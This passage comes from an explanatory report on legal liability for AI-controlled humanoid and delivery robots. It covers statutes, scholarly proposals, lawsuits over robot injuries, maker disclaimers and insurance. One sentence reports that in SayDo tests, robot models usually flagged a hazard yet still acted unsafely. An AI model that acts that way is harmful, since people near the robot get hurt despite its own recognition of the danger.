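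The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. In February 2026, State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026).

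### California's AB 316 and federal attempts to override state law

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers model suppliers as well as robot makers.

AB 316 does not create a new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A supplier could not argue that the robot "decided" to pour, but could argue that nobody could have foreseen it pouring over a patterned glove. AB 316 therefore probably changes q very little. Its main effect may be to stop a supplier from citing a lack of control over its model as an excuse.

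Some federal politicians want to limit liability under state law instead. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documentation of how the model works and where it fails. The shield would not cover recklessness. The proposal resembles the learned-intermediary rule, but it would cover claims about a surgical system's design as well as claims about its warnings. A supplier would gain more from disclosing a navigation error than from fixing it, unless surgeons read the disclosure and bought a better product.

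President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for proposals for a national law to replace them. The order cannot by itself abolish state injury claims, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* cites *Garcia* as an example of courts continuing to shape the law. Congress could limit such claims, as it did for medical devices. A federal shield would lower q in every state, whereas the failed Florida driver-assistance bill would have lowered it only in Florida.

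### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Strict liability rests partly on an argument that Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts, he thought manufacturers should pay because they can anticipate dangers and insure against them better than the public can.

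In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be liable for harm even if their systems had no defect.

Weil thinks negligence is too weak because it depends on identifying a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Nobody yet knows how to align an advanced model reliably, so a developer could take every usual precaution and still release a dangerous model. Strict liability would give a robot-model supplier a reason to find new precautions, or to delay release until it had some. But courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, and household robots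 would be hard to fit into that category if they became common.

His second proposal concerns disasters so large that no developer could pay for them. Suppose a supplier with $5 billion runs a million home robots. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flaw in its model will make every robot injure someone at once, causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the supplier expects to pay only $0.5 million of it, because it can't lose more than it has. The same flaw also causes five separate burns a year, each causing $1 million of harm. Removing the flaw would cost $20 million a year.

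Under ordinary strict liability, removing the flaw would save the supplier $5.5 million, too little to justify removing it. Weil would add punitive damages to the smaller cases to cover harm that nobody could collect damages for after a disaster. In this example, that adds $19.9 million per burn. Removing the flaw would then save the supplier $105 million, so the supplier would remove it.

The 1 in 10,000 chance is hard to estimate. If a jury thought it was 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be about ten times as high. Existing law also generally limits punitive damages to malicious or reckless conduct. The award in this example is about 20 times the compensatory damages, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages are constitutional.

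A supplier might also prevent the burns without reducing the larger danger, for instance by stopping its robots from handling hot water. Weil would therefore apply the extra damages to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the risk of disaster. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, though an insurer would need to estimate the same probabilities.

### Negligence and safe harbours

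Bryan Choi, a law professor, defends negligence liability in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems rather than the systems themselves. Negligence liability would reward a company that supplies AI models for robots for careful, well-documented work, but the company would gain little from searching for dangers that a reasonable developer wouldn't look for.

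There is also an economic argument against making suppliers pay for all the harm their robots cause. A home robot might prevent falls and spare relatives years of caregiving, but its supplier cannot charge for all of those benefits. Under full liability, the supplier might sell too few robots or leave the market, as the chemical companies did when implant patients sued them.

A safe harbour offers more certainty by protecting developers that meet a set standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from claims over what users do with their models.

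A broader safe harbour covering all injuries could make robots safer or more dangerous, depending on how much suppliers would otherwise pay for those injuries. Suppose a model causes $9 million of harm a year. Passing a standard safety test would cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of that harm. Finding and fixing the failures the test misses would cost another $2 million and prevent the other $6 million.

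| Supplier's share of losses without a safe harbour | What it buys without one | What it buys with one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Both improvements, leaving no harm | The test only, leaving $6m of harm |
| 30% | Neither, leaving $9m of harm | The test only, leaving $6m of harm |

At 30%, the supplier will not spend $2 million to save $0.9 million or $1.8 million, but it will spend that much on a test that frees it from all $2.7 million of its liability. A safe harbour therefore makes most sense where claimants can rarely prove a defect, and it would do harm in a state that adopted Weil's strict liability.

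The standard would also have to keep up with research. If it still required tests only with bare hands a year after someone published a failure involving gloves, a certified supplier would have no legal reason to retrain its model. Lawmakers could end the protection for any failure the supplier knew about, but that would give the supplier a reason not to look for failures.

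## Humanoid and delivery robots: what makers restrict, test and disclaim

Courts have rarely ruled on which injuries makers of humanoid and delivery robots must pay for. Makers still have to decide how hard a robot may hit, where customers may use it and what terms on injuries to write into the contract. Nisevic and Ge (2026) estimate in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, an analysis published by the Belgian university KU Leuven, that about 16,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, and they expect the cumulative total to pass 100,000 by 2027.

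### What a Figure AI engineer says he found

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots and trains its own vision-language-action model to control them. He sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims the company fired him for warning about dangers. Because this is an employment case, the court can decide it without ruling on whether the robots are defective.

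Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that the complaint describes impacts twenty times above the threshold of pain. Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull. Separately, a malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. The test results, if accurate, show how much force the hardware can produce. Figure could answer that its software would keep the robot much slower near people, but the refrigerator incident, if it happened, would weaken that answer.

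Gruendel also wrote a plan for making the robots safe enough for homes. He alleges that Figure showed a version to investors before a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion, and that its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, then cut the plan back. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), he also alleges that Figure dropped a certification for the robot's emergency stop and had no system for reporting incidents when he joined. He says the company removed one physical safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked.

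Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, five weeks after a favourable performance review. He says the company gave "change in business direction" as its reason. Figure later told CNBC that it had fired him for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods". A jury may treat a changing explanation as a sign that the real reason was something else, but the first explanation is known only from Gruendel's complaint, and his allegations remain unproven.

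### What such records are worth to an injured person

If a Figure 02 fractured a warehouse worker's skull, the worker's lawyers would ask for everything Gruendel describes. The force tests could prove that Figure knew of the danger, which would support a claim for failure to warn and perhaps punitive damages. The original safety plan, written by the company's own expert, could supply a reasonable alternative design. If Figure did remove a safety feature because of how it looked, a jury applying the risk-utility test would have little benefit to weigh against the risk.

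This gives managers and engineers different reasons to want things in writing. Suppose an engineer finds a danger that will cause $10 million of injuries and would cost $4 million to fix. Claimants will recover 30% of their losses without a written report and 80% with one.

| Company's decision | Cost without a report | Cost with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the danger in place | $3m | $8m |
| Fix it | $4m | $4m |

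Leaving the danger in place is $1 million cheaper than fixing it if there is no report, but $4 million more expensive if there is one. An engineer who wants the fix should therefore write the report, and a manager who doesn't want to pay for it has a reason to avoid a written record. Gruendel says that his weekly safety meetings became quarterly and that some of his messages to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, went unanswered. That is consistent with this incentive, but executives in a fast-growing company also cancel meetings because they are busy.

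Avoiding written records also has risks. An engineer can testify about a test that nobody wrote up, and California protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. A company could instead ask its lawyers to commission an investigation. Legal privilege might then keep the report from claimants, which could let the company learn about a danger at less legal risk, but privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts.

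A maker that keeps detailed logs of a robot's recordings to find safety faults could also face a privacy suit. CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims, imagines a home robot that misreads a child's movement and cuts the child's face. The family's lawyers obtain the recordings to prove the injury claim, and learn from them how much the robot had been filming in the house. The maker could reduce the privacy risk by saving only the seconds around a collision or emergency stop, which are the most useful for finding the fault.

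### The robot that kicked a boy

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China. The AI Incident Database lists the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the Urumqi Botanical Garden Amusement Park as the organisation that used it. The robot was performing close to children, with no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed.

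Nobody has established who or what controlled the kick. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* notes that such robots usually combine remote control with stored movements, but that is a general remark about these machines. The answer would affect both who should pay and what would have prevented the injury:

| What produced the kick | Main responsibility | What might have prevented it |
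|---|---|---|
| An operator pressed the wrong button | The operator and the venue | Barriers, or a lock on kicks when people are near |
| The robot played a stored routine | The venue, and perhaps the maker | A sensor that stops the routine when someone is in reach |
| A learned policy chose the movement | The maker, and perhaps the venue | Better training, or a limit on force |

Retraining wouldn't help a robot that was only replaying a stored routine.

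Nisevic and Ge think the public argument should not have started with who should pay. They would first ask why the robot was able to hurt a child, whether it could perceive its surroundings well enough, and whether anyone was meaningfully in control. These are good questions, and a court asks similar ones in a design-defect case. A claim over the kick would depend on whether a practicable sensor or force limit would have stopped it, so liability and prevention are less separate than their analysis suggests.

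Unitree had already been cautious about putting humanoids in homes. In March 2025 its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said that household humanoids were unlikely within two or three years because they raised more safety issues than industrial ones (Ngo, 2025, *China’s Unitree, behind world’s first kip-up humanoid robot, delays household models*). Delaying a household model does not keep children away from the models already on sale.

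Legit's *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, a version of the safety rules for Unitree's humanoids on a Slovenian website, tells users to stay at least one metre away, keep the robot in sight and not use it near children. It also lists demonstration and entertainment as intended uses. A maker that sells a robot for entertainment can easily foresee that children will come to watch. In a state that follows the Third Restatement, the maker could not rely on the warning alone when the robot kicks a child if a reasonable design change would have prevented the kick.

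### The delivery robot that reversed

Trudy Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University when a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her over on 22 September 2023. Her complaint, described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed into her leg as she walked behind it. According to the police report cited in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the robot then drove away and reversed a second time. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and she says doctors later found a spinal fracture.

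Starship gave the police the robot's video. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reports that an employee also asked for Perez's contact details so he could offer her insurance information and promotional codes.

Perez claims strict product liability and negligence. She alleges that the robot's sensors and self-driving software were defective, and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Her lawyers evidently don't know which, but Starship's control logs may show it. The answer may matter more for future safety than for who pays Perez, because Starship would generally have to pay for an employee's negligence too. Starship would need to improve operators' training or controls after a steering mistake, but change the robot itself after a sensor failure.

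Starship blames Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. Avride, another delivery-robot company, has also argued that a cyclist's negligence helped cause a collision with one of its robots in Austin, Texas, according to KUSJ-FM. These companies have no driver or owner to blame, so they have blamed the injured person. In Arizona, each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so if a jury assigned Perez 30% of the fault, Starship's share of the loss, q, would be at most 70%.

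The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* requires only that a delivery robot have a human agent "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", so a company could comply while nobody was watching a particular robot. FOX 10 Phoenix describes the law more strictly, as requiring a human who actively monitors each robot. If Perez could show that closer supervision would have prevented the collision, she could still argue that reasonable care required more than the statute did.

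Her product liability claim must also meet a test that the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) clarified in July. In *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Company*, a driver had fallen asleep and crossed the centre line in a Toyota that had no lane-departure warning. The court held that a claimant must prove both that a product was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. Even if Perez proves that the robot failed to detect people behind it, Starship could reply that a small, slow machine with that flaw is not unreasonably dangerous. How persuasive that reply is depends on whether the jury focuses on the robot's speed or on the harm a fall can do to a 73-year-old.

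### What makers restrict

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for NEO, a humanoid home robot, limit buyers to personal, domestic use. *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, reports that 1X also restricts the robot from handling hot, heavy or sharp objects. If the robot never lifts a kettle, it can't scald anyone with one, regardless of how its learned policy would have handled the task.

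This precaution makes 1X's product less useful. The restriction works best if software or hardware enforces it. If the robot's own model has to recognise that a pan is hot, the restriction fails when the model gets that wrong. Recognising the object would not be enough either, because when models acted unsafely in Alt's *SayDo* tests, they had usually flagged the hazard first. A cap on how much weight the arm can lift is more reliable because it does not depend on the model.

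Other makers rely more on the customer. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state in capital letters that Spot, a four-legged robot, is not intended for use in homes or near children. A disclaimer for Unitree's robot dogs rules out use near children, pregnant women, elderly or disabled people, or dense crowds, and makes users responsible for the consequences of their actions. The *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer* from EngineAI, a Chinese company, is the most detailed and covers all of its humanoids.

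| Maker and robot | Main restriction | Who has to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| 1X, NEO | Domestic use; limits on hot, heavy and sharp objects | 1X, if the robot itself enforces the limits |
| Boston Dynamics, Spot | Not for homes or use near children | The customer |
| Unitree, robot dogs | Not near vulnerable people or in dense crowds | The customer |
| EngineAI, humanoids | No people, pets or valuables within 5 metres | The operator |

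An operator who followed EngineAI's 5-metre rule could hardly use the robot indoors, because a circle with that radius covers about 79 square metres, more than many flats. The rule does not apply to handshakes, fist bumps and other close interaction, where the operator must instead obtain people's informed consent, move the robot slowly and be ready to stop it. If children or elderly people are present, the operator must also watch them throughout while controlling the robot, and is directly responsible for their safety.

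These rules would prevent injuries if people obeyed them, so they do more than shift risk. But a maker that knows customers want to put on shows for families can predict that many won't keep everyone 5 metres back. The rule will then mainly help the maker blame the operator. A sensor that stopped the robot when someone came within reach would protect a child even if the operator was looking the other way.

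### What American courts will enforce

Makers also try to limit what they owe after an injury. A manual for Unitree's B1 robot caps compensation under product liability at the purchase price. 1X's pre-order terms cap its total liability, including for negligence, at the deposit, though buyers must accept separate terms of sale before they receive a robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) withdraw the warranty if misuse, alteration or unauthorised repair caused a defect, and disclaim every other warranty.

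American courts give such terms little weight when a new product injures someone. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, presumes that limiting damages for injuries caused by consumer goods is unconscionable. Businesses have much more freedom to limit their liability for losses such as lost profits.

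*Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) shows why a bystander has an even stronger position than a buyer. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth and signed a form that limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing faulty parts. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while his wife, Helen, was driving, and she was hurt. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce the limit and allowed her claim, although she had not bought the car. Under 1X's current terms, the liability section applies only as far as New Jersey law permits.

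A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. EngineAI treats any use of its robot as acceptance of its terms, but a boy in the audience isn't using the robot. The European ban on contracting out of liability protects buyers more than American law does, but under both, a bystander keeps the right to bring a claim.

| Term | Buyer whom the robot injures | Bystander whom the robot injures |
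|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer of warranties | Can still sue over a defect or negligence | Not bound |
| Cap on damages | Courts usually ignore it for injuries | Not bound |
| Arbitration clause | Often has to use a private arbitrator | Usually not bound |
| Prohibited use | May recover less for ignoring it | Not bound, but the maker can blame the user |
| Indemnity, a promise to repay the maker | Works like a waiver, so courts usually reject it | Still gets paid, but the buyer may have to repay the maker |

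An arbitration clause changes who decides a claim but does not formally reduce the claim. Arbitrators usually decide in private, so other makers and insurers learn as little from their decisions as from a confidential settlement. 1X's pre-order terms send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, rather than to arbitration.

An indemnity can shift far more money. If a warehouse company agrees to cover a robot maker's losses, an injured visitor can still sue the maker and collect, but the maker's q may fall to zero. American courts generally enforce such promises between businesses, though many require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. Renting robots out, as Boston Dynamics does and 1X plans to do, would not avoid strict liability in California, whose Supreme Court extended it in 1970 to companies that lease products.

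Suppliers of robot models use similar language. Developers who give their models away often choose the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. A robot maker that offers its customers a warranty must protect the model's contributors against claims arising from that warranty. The licence cannot bind someone the robot injures, but that person might first have to show that a licensed model is a product.

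Even an unenforceable term can reduce what a maker pays. An injured buyer who reads that compensation is limited to the purchase price may never call a lawyer. The term then lowers the maker's q without making anyone safer.

### A safer design for a learned policy

A claimant who needs to show a reasonable alternative design for a robot's learned policy could propose a different training method, an earlier version of the policy, or a physical limit on the robot. The claimant must prove that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and published safety results are sometimes not enough to do so.

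In *SafeVLA-Bench*, for example, extra safety training cut one policy's unsafe runs by 39%, from 15.0% to 9.2%. If that were the only evidence, and the reduction carried over from simulation to real injuries, there would be a 39% chance that the training would have prevented a particular injury, so the claim would fail. On this theory, a company could skip training that would prevent about four in ten injuries and owe nothing for any of them.

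The *RoboShackles* training looks much better for claimants because it cut unsafe actions by about 90%, but a court would want to know whether the retrained robot could still do its job. A benchmark useful in court would report how often the same policy safely completes ordinary tasks and how often it refuses dangerous ones.

Claimants can get around this problem by replaying the accident's recorded sensor data through the retrained policy. If the policy stopped the robot in 95 of 100 runs, that would be strong evidence even if its average improvement was small.

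If the proposed alternative design limits the arm's force, an engineer can test whether the permitted force would have broken a bone. A rival product can also help the claimant, as General Motors' Super Cruise helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*. Someone scalded by another company's robot could point to 1X's restriction on hot objects. The robot's maker would answer that a kitchen robot that can't touch a hot pan is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. Courts are often receptive to that argument, so the claimant would do better to propose a robot that pours only when no hand is near.

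### Why switching off a walking robot is dangerous

Cutting the power stops a factory arm but makes a humanoid fall over, so humanoids don't fit the usual assumption in machinery safety rules that a machine is safe once its power is off. EngineAI warns that its emergency stop cuts the power at once and that the robot immediately collapses. Its T800 model weighs 84.5 kilograms, so pressing the stop button to protect a child could make the robot fall on that child. For lesser faults the company recommends a "damping mode", in which the robot loses its balance and sinks slowly. The robot may also tip over if it loses its connection more than 30 metres from the controller.

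Existing standards only partly cover this problem. ISO, the international standards body, revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Its standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. A 2016 technical specification lists how much force different parts of the body can take from a collaborative robot before it hurts, and engineers can compare the results of tests like Gruendel's with those limits. By 2025 an ISO working group was also drafting ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. Because that standard is for industrial robots, it would not settle what a humanoid should do when a toddler grabs its leg.

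AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* overstates the legal gap when it argues that product liability assumes clear human oversight and predictable products, and that robots break both assumptions. A court can find a robot defective because it is unpredictable, and the *Barker* test does not depend on whether anyone was supervising it. The article is more convincing about missing standards. Proposals to vary liability by how well a company followed a safety framework require a mature framework, and embodied AI has none.

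Without a standard, neither a claimant nor a careful maker can rely on an agreed rule or test to prove their case, so each side has to hire experts to argue about what a good robot would have done. That makes small claims too expensive to bring and makes it hard for a maker to predict whether an extra precaution will reduce its liability.

### What insurance covers

A lawyer quoted by KYMA says that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance for each delivery robot. If a fractured spine led to an award of $600,000, the minimum policy would leave $500,000 uncovered. A large company could pay that itself, but if the company were a start-up with few assets, the injured person would bear the loss.

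A low policy limit also gives an insurer reason to reward makers for preventing accidents, but little reason to reward them for making serious accidents milder. If a softer bumper turned a $600,000 injury into a $150,000 one, this insurer would save nothing, because it would pay $100,000 either way. A rear sensor that prevented the collision would save it the full $100,000. No maker can rule out falls and blows from a humanoid, and much of the purpose of force limits is to make the resulting injuries less severe, which an insurer with a low limit has little reason to reward when the injuries are serious.

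If a home robot injures a visitor, the family's liability insurance will often pay if the family was careless. It may not pay if the family did nothing wrong and the robot's control policy failed, so the visitor would have to claim against the maker. The maker needs its own product liability insurance for that claim, and an exclusion could remove the cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers wrote the first AI exclusions with text and images in mind, but a vision-language-action model produces movements. If a court decided that the exclusion covered those movements too, a well-funded maker would bear the whole loss itself and have more reason to prevent it, while a maker without money would be left uninsured.
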